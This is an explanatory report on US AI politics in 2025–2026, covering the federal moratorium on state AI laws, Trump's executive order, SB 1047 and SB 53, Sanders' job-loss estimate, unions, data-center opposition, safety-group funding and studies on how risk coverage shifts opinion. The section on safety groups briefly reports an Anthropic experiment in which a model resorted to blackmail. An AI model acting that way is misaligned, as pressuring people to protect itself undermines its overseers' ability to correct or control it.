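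Republicans in the states objected too, including allies of Trump. According to PBS, a majority of Republican governors signed a letter against the ban, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary. Sanders supported the rest of the budget bill, Pluribus News reported. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who had worked at Google for five years, objected that the ban would last a decade, which he called "a lifetime in technology".

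Senate Republicans were using a procedure that lets budget measures pass with a simple majority, but the Senate's parliamentarian can reject provisions that aren't really about the budget. Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money, so states that wanted the money would have to hold off on regulating AI. This made the ban look more voluntary, but it gave senators from rural states another reason to object.

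Blackburn changed position twice in two days. She had planned to strike the ban, but on June 29 she agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years and to exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. The last exemption mattered in Tennessee, which had passed protections for its musicians and other artists. Critics then noticed that the exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems (Axios, 2025). A company could have used that phrase to challenge almost any of them in court.

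Child safety advocates, Republican governors and many House Republicans protested, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senate Scraps Controversial AI Moratorium In Overnight Voting Session*. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day, saying that the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and offered her amendment after all. It passed 99 to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1. The Senate had taken at least 45 votes in that session, and hers was the only amendment that had passed.

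Far fewer Republicans opposed the ban than the tally suggests. They held 53 seats, so the 47 Democrats and their allies needed only four Republicans for a majority. Once Blackburn had left the deal and the ban was clearly going to lose, its supporters gained nothing by voting for it. MeriTalk reported that even Cruz voted to strike it. He had suggested a voice vote, which leaves no record of individual positions, but according to Axios, Blackburn insisted on a recorded one. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, voted for the ban.

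### The defense bill

The ban's supporters tried again that fall. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential. Trump endorsed the idea on November 18. Sacks led the final push, and Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz argued for a federal standard that would override state laws, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

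On December 2, Scalise gave up on putting the plan in the defense bill, which he said "wasn't the best place" for it. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported that several Republican lawmakers and governors had fiercely opposed the plan. It is harder to say how much their opposition contributed this time. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats could have held this one up by themselves. Members of the defense committees also resisted, perhaps because they didn't want a dispute over AI to delay the military's budget.

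Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, an analysis from an AI policy publication, blamed the supporters' strategy. They had twice proposed to block state laws without offering a meaningful federal replacement, which united child safety groups, Bannon's followers, safety advocates and the left against them both times. I think this is mostly right. When Blackburn left the deal with Cruz, she said states should keep their laws "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy, so she objected more to blocking state laws before a federal law was in place than to preemption itself. By January 2026 she was promoting her own bill for a single federal rulebook with protections for children and creators, which she said Trump had asked her to introduce.

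### The December order

Nine days after Scalise gave up, Trump signed his executive order. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one put pressure on the states instead. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the most "onerous" laws, and directed it to deny the states that had them some of their remaining broadband money, as far as the law allowed. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. Sacks and Kratsios were to draft a bill for Congress.

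That bill would spare state laws on child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI. These exceptions resemble some of what Blackburn had asked for in June, which suggests that the critics had some influence. But the exceptions apply only to the proposed bill, and the sections on lawsuits and grants do not expressly protect a state with a chatbot law for children.

The critics stopped two bills but not the order. Axios' *Cacophony of grifters* blamed infighting for that failure. Trump's supporters were feuding that week over Candace Owens, antisemitism and a podcaster's sexuality, and Axios described their reaction to several policies, including the order, as "mostly crickets". Raheem Kassam of The National Pulse complained that companies could now deal with the administration "virtually unencumbered by scrutiny from the base".

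The feuds may have hurt, but Mitchell reported that Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, still objected. A simpler explanation is that an executive order needs no votes. In Congress, the critics had Democrats on their side, Republican majorities so small that a few members could decide the outcome, and bills that Republican leaders badly wanted to pass. None of that helped with an order, because they had to persuade Trump, and Sacks was advising him on AI.

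The conservative critics could therefore block a law when Democrats also opposed it, but they had not shown that they could pass one or change the president's mind. The accelerationists could get Trump to sign an executive order, but an order leaves state laws in force unless a court strikes them down or a state abandons them to protect its federal funding. The next president can also revoke it, as Trump had revoked Biden's.

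### The May 2026 letter

In May 2026, more than 60 of Trump's allies asked him in a letter for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous AI systems before release, according to Axios' *Scoop*. They asked for much more than the evangelical ministers had a year before. The signers included Bannon and the activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser. Humans First, a conservative group that believes technology should serve humans and not replace them, organized the letter.

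The signatories compared advanced AI to nuclear systems and aviation, two industries where the government must approve a design before anyone can use it. They warned that AI could help people design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. Testing might detect these dangers, but it would do much less about the job losses that Bannon had been predicting, because a model can pass every safety test and still do a bookkeeper's work.

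Demanding federal approval is also awkward for a movement that had spent the previous year defending state authority. The two positions are compatible if states can add their own requirements to the federal minimum, but conservatives who joined the fight over federalism may not want a federal licensing office.

Most White House officials still believed that America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light and striking down most state AI laws. Axios reported that they were weighing several ways to increase oversight as more powerful models arrived, but even those who favored testing had backed away from requiring government approval.

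## Which Democrats, unions and campaign groups took up AI risk?

The American left had no single position on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, and most unions worried mainly about AI's effect on workers, while the California state senator Scott Wiener tried to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom and several of California's Democrats in Congress resisted the strictest rules. Residents in dozens of states fought data centers, usually over electricity bills, water or noise. Nonprofits that feared human extinction had spent a decade addressing experts and officials, and in 2025 they began paying YouTube creators to reach the general public. Many of these people found conservative allies, though they agreed less about which policies they wanted than about what they opposed.

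### SB 1047

Wiener's SB 1047 divided California's Democrats in the summer of 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to give the state attorney general a safety plan and keep the ability to switch a model off, and it would have let the attorney general hold them liable if a model caused harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

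Wiener weakened the bill to win over the industry. Government Technology's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reported that he took several suggestions from Anthropic, giving up a new state agency for AI and narrowing the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. He also dropped the threat of perjury charges and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic still would not endorse the bill, although it told Newsom that California needed some rules for AI.

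Supporters of SB 1047 had different reasons for backing it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio feared catastrophe. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes a chatbot, called his support a "tough call" but thought the state should regulate AI like any other technology that puts the public at risk. More than 125 entertainment figures signed a letter urging Newsom to approve the bill, and the screen actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, endorsed it. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, the union's letter seemed to come from people who objected to AI copying their voices and taking their jobs, and who would back almost any bill against AI. SB 1047 would have done little to prevent voice copying or job losses.

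Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill. An industry coalition argued in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that the state should regulate the misuse of models and leave their development alone. Eight California Democrats in the House also asked for a veto, among them Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley. Two of the eight, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), explained their objections to the speaker of the state assembly:

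- Nobody yet had reliable tests or standards for dangerous AI, so developers would have to meet requirements that science could not support.
- A terrorist needs equipment and materials as well as advice, so the federal government should control those.
- Developers would stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and adapt, or would release them from another state, where Californians could still get them.
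- If only a few large companies had to comply, they could influence the regulators to protect their own power.
- The bill dealt with speculative misuse instead of scams and fake pornography, which were already hurting people.

Models cross state lines easily, which is a good argument for a national law. Lofgren called for one again when she praised the veto in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). But Congress had not passed one, and Wiener complained that, apart from banning TikTok, it had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks". The lack of reliable tests was a harder problem for Wiener, though it is also a reason to worry about releasing the models.

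Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, complaining that it covered too few developers and could give the public "a false sense of security". Lofgren and Eshoo had made nearly the opposite objection, that it demanded too much of developers. Newsom also wanted a law to consider how people use a model. SB 1047 would have set the same strict standards for a huge model whether it suggested recipes or helped run a hospital, but would not have applied them to a small model used in a hospital.

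The disagreement is partly about whether the danger lies in the model or in its use. A hospital can check a diagnostic tool because it knows what the tool is for. But if a general model can explain how to make a pathogen, releasing it is dangerous whatever its developer intends, and a rule about risky uses may come too late. Newsom accepted part of this argument. He rejected the view that California had no role in national security risks, and wrote that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. He seems to have found the decision close, since he told the *Los Angeles Times* earlier that month that decisions on such bills depended on "who the last person on the call was".

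Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI rules, then wrote to the Democrats who had asked for the veto. In *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, MacKenzie writes that the group pressed them to pass national versions of the parts they had praised, such as protection for whistleblowers. California legislated instead, when Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it leaves out SB 1047's liability for catastrophes.

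### Sanders and the 97 million jobs

On October 6, 2025, Sanders released *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (Senate HELP Committee, 2025), a report written by his staff at the committee, which is responsible for health and labor. It estimated that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years. Sanders promoted the report in an op-ed for Fox News (Sullivan, 2025), so he was evidently looking for conservative readers too.

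The staff got their figure in four steps:

1. They took 15,638 tasks, covering 774 occupations, from a federal database of job descriptions.
2. They asked GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, whether AI or machines could do each task within ten years: fully, partly, only with a human involved, or not at all.
3. They averaged the ratings for each occupation, counting its core tasks double, and converted the result into a percentage of workers displaced.
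4. They multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023 and added up the results.

Take an invented occupation with 100,000 workers, two core tasks and one supplemental task. The staff do not give their scale, but suppose that a fully automated task scores 1, a partly automated one 0.5 and any other 0. If AI can do one core task fully, the other partly and the supplemental task not at all, the occupation's score is

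(2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / (2 + 2 + 1) = 0.6

and the method predicts that 60,000 people will lose their jobs.

The conversion from tasks to jobs is the weakest step. If software did 60% of a bookkeeper's work, each bookkeeper could serve two and a half times as many clients. Employment would fall by 60% only if clients bought no more bookkeeping at the lower price and bookkeepers took on no new work. The newsletter Faster, Please! made a similar criticism. The method, which predicts the loss of 40% of registered nurses' jobs, also leaves out employers' installation costs and whether customers would accept the machines.

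Sanders's staff did not report checking GPT-4.1's ratings against anything. A model trained on human writing tends to repeat human guesses about AI, and a different question might have produced a very different total. AEI, a free-market think tank, recalled that a small change in method had once moved an estimate of AI job loss from 47% to 9%. The staff put their number in the title, though they admitted that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that their analysis had all the limitations of ChatGPT.

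Some of the criticism was no better than the estimate. AEI compared the estimate with the 480 to 720 million job separations expected in an ordinary decade, but many of those are people leaving positions that someone else then fills, whereas Sanders's staff were counting jobs that would disappear. ITIF, a think tank close to the technology industry, wrongly claimed in *Bernie Sanders’ Worker Dystopia* (2025) that the staff had relied on a ranking of tasks by complexity. Its example of insurance underwriters was useful, though. An earlier forecast had put them at the highest risk from automation, but their number grew by 16.4% between 2013 and 2021.

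Critics on the left also disliked the method. In *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*, Muldowney (2025) objected that the staff had consulted a chatbot and not workers facing displacement, and had uncritically repeated forecasts by Amodei and Musk. She supported many of the proposed remedies.

Sanders proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a tax on robots, and doubling union membership. He also proposed that workers at large companies get at least 20% of the stock and elect at least 45% of the board. The case for these remedies hardly depends on how many jobs AI destroys. If it destroyed only 5 million, the case for a robot tax would be weaker, but the case for putting workers on boards would be about as strong.

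### Other Democrats

Other Democrats made less sweeping proposals on AI. In September 2025, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona published "AI for America," a plan for AI companies to pay into a fund for retraining workers and improving the power grid. Kelly assumed that the industry would keep growing and wanted it to share the gains.

Newsom remained the most important Democrat who favored lighter regulation, though he did not oppose every rule. Two weeks after signing SB 53, he vetoed a bill by Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, that would have stopped employers from relying mainly on software to discipline or fire people. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado had reservations when he signed his state's law against algorithmic discrimination, and in 2025 he supported the idea of a federal pause on state AI laws. Both men governed states with many technology companies, so they had an economic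 as well as a political reason to be cautious about regulation.

### What the unions wanted

The AFL-CIO, a federation of 63 unions representing nearly 15 million workers, concentrated on the states. In July 2025, just after the Senate struck the proposed ban on state AI laws, it set up a task force to write model bills for legislators. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's labor federation, was one of the chairs. She said, "We cannot allow AI and technology to be our next NAFTA", referring to the 1990s trade agreement that many unions blame for sending factory jobs to Mexico (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces*, 2025).

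In October the federation published eight principles, *Artificial Intelligence: Principles to Protect Workers* (2025). Under these principles, employers would have to bargain with workers before introducing AI and give notice of job cuts. A human would review automated decisions about pay, discipline and firing, and workers could appeal. Companies would need consent to collect data about their staff, and would have to get artists' permission and pay them before training AI on their work. The federation did not ask anyone to stop building more powerful models, and it said technology could make jobs better and safer.

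Gonzalez spoke more dramatically at the launch, saying that unregulated AI "poses an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity", according to the AFL-CIO. The term "existential threat" came from the debate about extinction, but the demands were about bargaining, surveillance and unfair dismissal.

The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, wanted a human operator in every autonomous vehicle. They pushed bills to require this in Massachusetts, California and Texas, where the company Aurora was starting to run trucks with nobody inside. In a Teamsters (2025) statement, a Texas leader of the union called the rule "common sense". California's legislature passed such a bill in 2024. The next day, Governor Newsom proposed rules to allow driverless trucks, and the Teamsters (2024) accused him of putting corporate profit above good jobs and safety. He vetoed the bill that September.

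The Teamsters gave both safety and jobs as reasons for requiring a human operator in driverless trucks, but only the jobs argument would still apply if the trucks proved safer than human drivers. Paying an operator also cancels most of the savings that make the trucks attractive, so the rule works much like a ban. Rob Atkinson, who runs the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, thought unions should instead ask Congress for better programs for displaced workers.

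The screen actors relied more on contracts than on legislation. In July 2025, video game performers ended a strike of nearly a year with a deal that requires companies to get their consent before making digital replicas of them and to disclose how they use the replicas. Performers can also suspend that consent during a strike, TRT World reported, so companies can't use the replicas to make new material while the performers are striking. Dockworkers had won protections against automation in a similar way. Unions can negotiate such contracts without a governor's approval, but fewer than one in ten American workers belong to a union.

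### The fight over data centers

Local opposition to data centers involved far more places than any of these campaigns. Estimates of its size usually come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, as S&P Global explains. The table combines Data Center Watch's early summary, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, with later updates and a report by Fortune (2026).

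| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Opposition groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two years to early 2025 | $64 billion | at least 142, in 24 states |
| April–June 2025 | $98 billion (20 projects) | no figure |
| All of 2025 | at least $156 billion | 396 by year's end |
| January–March 2026 | more than $130 billion (at least 75 projects) | 833 |

The "blocked or delayed" totals include both projects that a town has stopped and projects that open six months late, and only $18 billion of the first $64 billion was blocked. A few huge projects can also dominate a quarter's total. Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* calls the second half of 2025 a turning point, but the *Q2 2025 Update* put $98 billion of projects in the second quarter alone, leaving only about $58 billion for the other three quarters combined. Data Center Watch sells these reports, so it has some reason to make the trend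 sound dramatic. The growth in the number of groups is probably better evidence that opposition was spreading, although some of that growth may come from a more thorough search.

Opponents won some large fights. In Prince William County, Virginia, residents and a battlefield preservation group sued over zoning changes for a multibillion-dollar project. A state appeals court ruled for them in March 2026 and both developers gave up, according to the University of Florida. The county had spent more than $1.7 million defending the plan. State legislators responded too. Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* (2026) cites a law firm's count of over 200 bills on data centers in 2025, 40 of which became law.

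Residents most often complained about electricity bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of green space. One of them, Lorraine McAvoy, told local reporters that the cost of new infrastructure "doesn't go to the developer" but to everyone who uses the utility. Higher utility costs were also the top worry in a national survey that Blue Rose Research ran in early 2026. It showed people random pairs from a list of worries about data centers, and they picked higher utility costs in 64% of the pairs that included them.

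Hardly any of this opposition was about AI safety, and a person could oppose a data center without objecting to superintelligence. Only one of the 11 worries in that survey, the loss of jobs to AI, was about what the data center's computers would do. Opposition also depended on the source of power. Blue Rose found that 53% would support a nearby data center that ran mainly on wind or solar power, compared with 31% for one that ran on coal or gas. The survey was for a climate campaign, and its wording encouraged people to compare energy sources, but the difference is large.

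### The safety groups and their money

The organized movement against extinction risk began with donors and experts. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on research and on persuading elite institutions to take the risk seriously. The most influential donors were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early employee of Skype. Their money helped train people who found jobs in AI companies, think tanks and the federal government.

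This approach did little to persuade the public. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below jobs and relationships. Safety groups then turned to people who already had an audience. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, received about 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid another channel to make received 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute funded 30 media projects and advertised a budget of $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley, California, required participating creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society.

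The pursuit of views could tempt video makers to exaggerate. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a model resorted to blackmail. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail deep in the company's paper, after which it reached 10 million views. Hank Green's science channel made a sponsored episode with ControlAI, but Green said he leaned toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

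Opponents describe all this as a lobby funded by rich donors. Super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections) backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump accuse the "doomers" of promoting rules that would favor Anthropic, in which Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors. This is a real conflict of interest, because the two donors could profit if regulation hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic.

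The theory fits some of the movement's demands better than others. Anthropic might cope with safety tests more easily than a small competitor, but a ban on superintelligence would stop its most ambitious work. Majorities also supported safety rules in polls that no safety group had paid for. The donors' money probably did draw attention to extinction, the danger that people ranked lowest when they chose for themselves.

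Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who criticizes the company's safety practices, denied that safety advocates were trying to help AI companies. But he saw "a real risk" that many were too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them.

### Does talk of extinction help the companies?

In December 2025 Sanders wrote in *The Guardian* of a "very real fear" that superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet, as Muldowney reported. The next spring he held a panel on this with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. But some of the harshest criticism of the safety groups also came from the left. Bender and Hanna (2026) mocked the event clip by clip in their podcast *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*. Their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, objected to the panel's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons. She said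 everyone understands that people decide whether to build and use a bomb, but the panel treated AI itself as making the decisions, and so lost sight of the people who build it and profit from it.

Scherer made a related argument about jobs in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*. He said that when politicians accept that AI is about to transform everything, they debate policy on the industry's terms. Employers can then use the threat of replacement to demand harder work for less pay, or blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. He thought a stock market crash was a bigger danger to workers than automation.

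The companies' behavior is the best evidence against the idea that warnings of extinction serve them. Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which such warnings had inspired, and later backed campaigns against the people who gave the warnings. The fear may have helped companies raise money at first, then become a nuisance when legislators acted on it. Maréchal's complaint about responsibility doesn't fit SB 1047 well either, since the bill would have made developers liable for what their models did.

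Scherer's argument depends partly on AI being too unreliable to replace many people. He cites a 2025 study in which AI tools slowed programmers down by 19%, but coding tools have since improved so much that the result is a poor guide to later tools.

### Where left and right joined

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, was the clearest case of left and right asking for the same thing. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed it, and so did the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The signatures of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio gave it scientific credibility, and Prince Harry's helped it get news coverage.

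All of them could accept the statement because it is short and leaves out the hard questions of who would decide that scientists agreed, how anyone would measure public support, and what would happen if China carried on.

Bills have to be more specific, and the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut introduced several in the Senate in 2025:

- The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, from July, would let people sue companies that train AI on their personal data or copyrighted work without consent.
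- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from September, would make developers submit the most advanced systems to a testing program in the Energy Department before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those who refused.
- The GUARD Act, from October, would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbots disclose that they are not human.

Together, the bills included measures for artists, safety groups and parents. The testing bill went further than SB 1047 because it would have required companies to take part in a government program before releasing a model.

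Hawley also shared some of the unions' aims. Reason's *MAGA Conservatives, Unions Want To Crush Driverless Trucks* (2025) reported that he was planning a bill to require a human operator in every autonomous vehicle, much as the Teamsters wanted. Godoy reported that the Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, who had spoken at the 2024 Republican convention, called the proposed ban on state AI laws "a disaster for communities and working people". Sanders and Hawley both wanted companies to report layoffs caused by automation.

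The alliances lasted into 2026. Bannon, Beck, Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader endorsed a declaration on keeping humans in charge of AI, alongside labor unions and a conservative think tank. That June, delegates at the Teamsters' convention gave Hawley "rousing applause", according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026). They also welcomed two Democrats, Cory Booker and Ro Khanna. Khanna had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 two years earlier. But the union's spokesperson praised Hawley for supporting faster contract negotiations, which matter to Teamsters regardless of AI.

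These people could work together on particular bills, and they had proposals in common on testing, children and driverless trucks, but they were not yet a coalition with a program. Sanders wanted workers to own more of the companies that use AI, while Hawley wanted to reserve whole categories of work for humans. The industry could satisfy some of them without satisfying the rest. If data center developers built their own wind farms and paid for their own power lines, many residents would have little left to oppose. Proof that superintelligence was safe would meet the first condition of the Future of Life Institute's statement, but it would not protect Teamsters' jobs.

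## Does coverage change what people think about AI?

Reading about AI's dangers makes people somewhat more worried, at least for a few minutes afterward. In experiments with 10,800 people in 2024, headlines about AI causing human extinction slightly raised readers' estimates of that danger and did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. There is much less evidence that coverage makes AI a higher priority for people or leads them to act. Campaigners who fear extinction disagree about whether to talk about that risk or about AI's effects on jobs and children, and there isn't enough experimental evidence so far to settle the question.

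Worry, importance and action need separate evidence because one can change without the others.

### Worry

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest experiments, published in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They randomly assigned each person to a control group that read nothing or to a group that read five headlines with opening lines on one topic, which was extinction, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

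Participants then rated what AI could cause. In the later studies, they instead rated how likely various harms were within ten years and how much those harms would matter. The table shows how much the ratings of people who had read about extinction differed from the control group's.

| Rating | Scale | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | no figure | +0.25 |
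| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | no figure | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | no figure | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | no figure | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An increase of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 readers in 100 moving up one point and the rest staying put. Only the two figures in the first row and the +0.18 below them remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses, so without the correction, three or four tests would probably have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no headline had any effect.

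The last row bears on the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from what AI is already doing. The −0.42 is the largest figure in the table, is in the direction the critics predicted, and narrowly missed significance. But the June study, which was larger and had each of its 4,800 participants rate every statement instead of one, found no such effect. In February, readers of the extinction headlines became more worried about immediate harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post on these findings, treats them as an example of a general rule that worries about AI add to each other, but the results are too mixed to support such a rule. Some of the February increase may also have come simply from thinking about AI, since the control group hadn't just read anything about it.

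Talk of extinction might distract institutions even if it doesn't distract individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show how such talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For example, a Senate committee that holds a hearing on extinction has less time for deepfakes.

Longer texts can also change opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterward, the readers were less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make AI safe. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more afraid of losing control of AI, which is surprising given what they had just read.

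The researchers' main experiment tested the effect of wording. Another 718 people read neutral articles that described AI either in human terms, as something that "thinks" and "decides", or in plainer technical terms. The wording made little or no difference, so an article's content probably matters more than whether it makes AI sound like a person. But these readers were unusually attentive, since the researchers paid them $16.50 each and excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test.

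Arguments for AI risk seem to persuade people less when they also hear counterarguments. In September 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts, a research group, reported on what they called a "casual little survey" that presented about 500 people with arguments for AI risk. According to PulseAugur's automatic summary, *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, perceived risk rose by an average of 1.3% when the researchers left out the counterarguments. Whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons also affected how much their estimates changed.

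Some studies count persuasion in a way that makes it look easier. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* describes a test of 500 Americans and Dutch people, in which between 26% and 64% became more aware of the danger, depending on what they read or watched. The study counted anyone whose estimate of the danger rose as more aware, and grouped people whose estimates fell with those whose estimates stayed the same. If people's answers varied slightly at random each time, this method would still count many of them as more aware.

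### A talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people surveyed before and after a Harvard book event in March 2026. Their views shifted in both directions. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for about 13 minutes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. He then took questions for about 35 minutes from the moderator, Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and for another 13 from the audience.

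On average, these people put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after it, assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The average estimate rose by 12 points among people who had heard only a little about the subject and by 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

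The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their average estimate before Soares spoke was about three times the average among AI researchers in a 2023 survey with a similar question. Forty people answered the first survey but can't be matched to a second, and some of them may have left because they were unimpressed. There was no comparison group, and people who have just applauded a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him. Soares also had an interest in finding that his argument persuades people.

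Newcomers changed their estimates more than experienced listeners did. Both groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain the difference. It seems that hearing the argument for the first time can change people's estimates a good deal, and that hearing it again has less effect.

### Importance

Even people who expect AI to cause extinction rarely make it a political priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, Jain found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but didn't name AI as a top issue, which leaves only about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction named AI, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Coverage could therefore persuade millions more people that AI is likely to cause extinction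 without much changing how they rank it among political issues.

Answers to a different question show that AI did become more prominent in people's minds. Since 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on public awareness of existential risks, has asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. The share who mentioned AI, robots or computers rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023 and 15% in April 2024. It reached 24% in December 2025 (Otto, *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*) and 34% in 2026 (Existential Risk Observatory, *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*).

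With samples of 300, the margin of error for a change between two of these surveys is about 5 to 7 points. The rise from 12% to 15% could therefore be chance, but the later increases are too large for that. The group suggests that faster progress in AI and media attention to AI systems going rogue caused the latest increase. That may be right, but the group surveyed different people each time and didn't ask what they had read. The respondents were Prolific users, not a random sample, and Otto himself doubted that the 24% figure itself meant much. The question also compares AI only with other causes of extinction, not with everyday concerns such as the cost of living.

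### The extinction statement and Adam Raine

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by the Seismic Foundation, used worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025 to see what catches people's attention. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the one-sentence statement on extinction came out, but even the peak was low. The international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through both events.

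Searches for "AI suicide" rose after three deaths: a man in Belgium in 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III of Florida in 2024, and 16-year-old Adam Raine of California in 2025. Raine died in April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. Coverage of the lawsuit caused a sharp increase in searches, and this time searches for "AI regulation" rose too.

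Trippenbach and colleagues explain the response with two findings from psychology. People judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, and they engage more with information that relates to their own lives. Most parents can imagine losing a child far more easily than they can imagine a superintelligence. In Seismic's focus groups, people repeatedly brought up Setzer and Raine without being prompted, which suggests that these stories stayed with them.

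The search data are weaker evidence about regulation. Google Trends shows relative interest, not the number of searches, and these figures are worldwide. News of a super PAC opposed to AI regulation came out in the same week as the lawsuit and could also have prompted searches. Someone alarmed by the 2023 statement might also have searched for "Geoffrey Hinton" or "AI risk" instead of "AI extinction".

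The Raine story did not visibly change where the public ranked AI among national problems. The share of Americans naming technology as the most important problem stayed below 0.5% in Gallup's polls that October and November. The story may have had more effect on legislators. Two months after the lawsuit, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill to ban AI companions for minors.

### Action

Seismic also tested which messages might move people to act. On October 20 and 21, 2025, it surveyed 1,063 Americans from opt-in panels about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them take an action such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. Blue Rose used the same method, MaxDiff, to rank issues.

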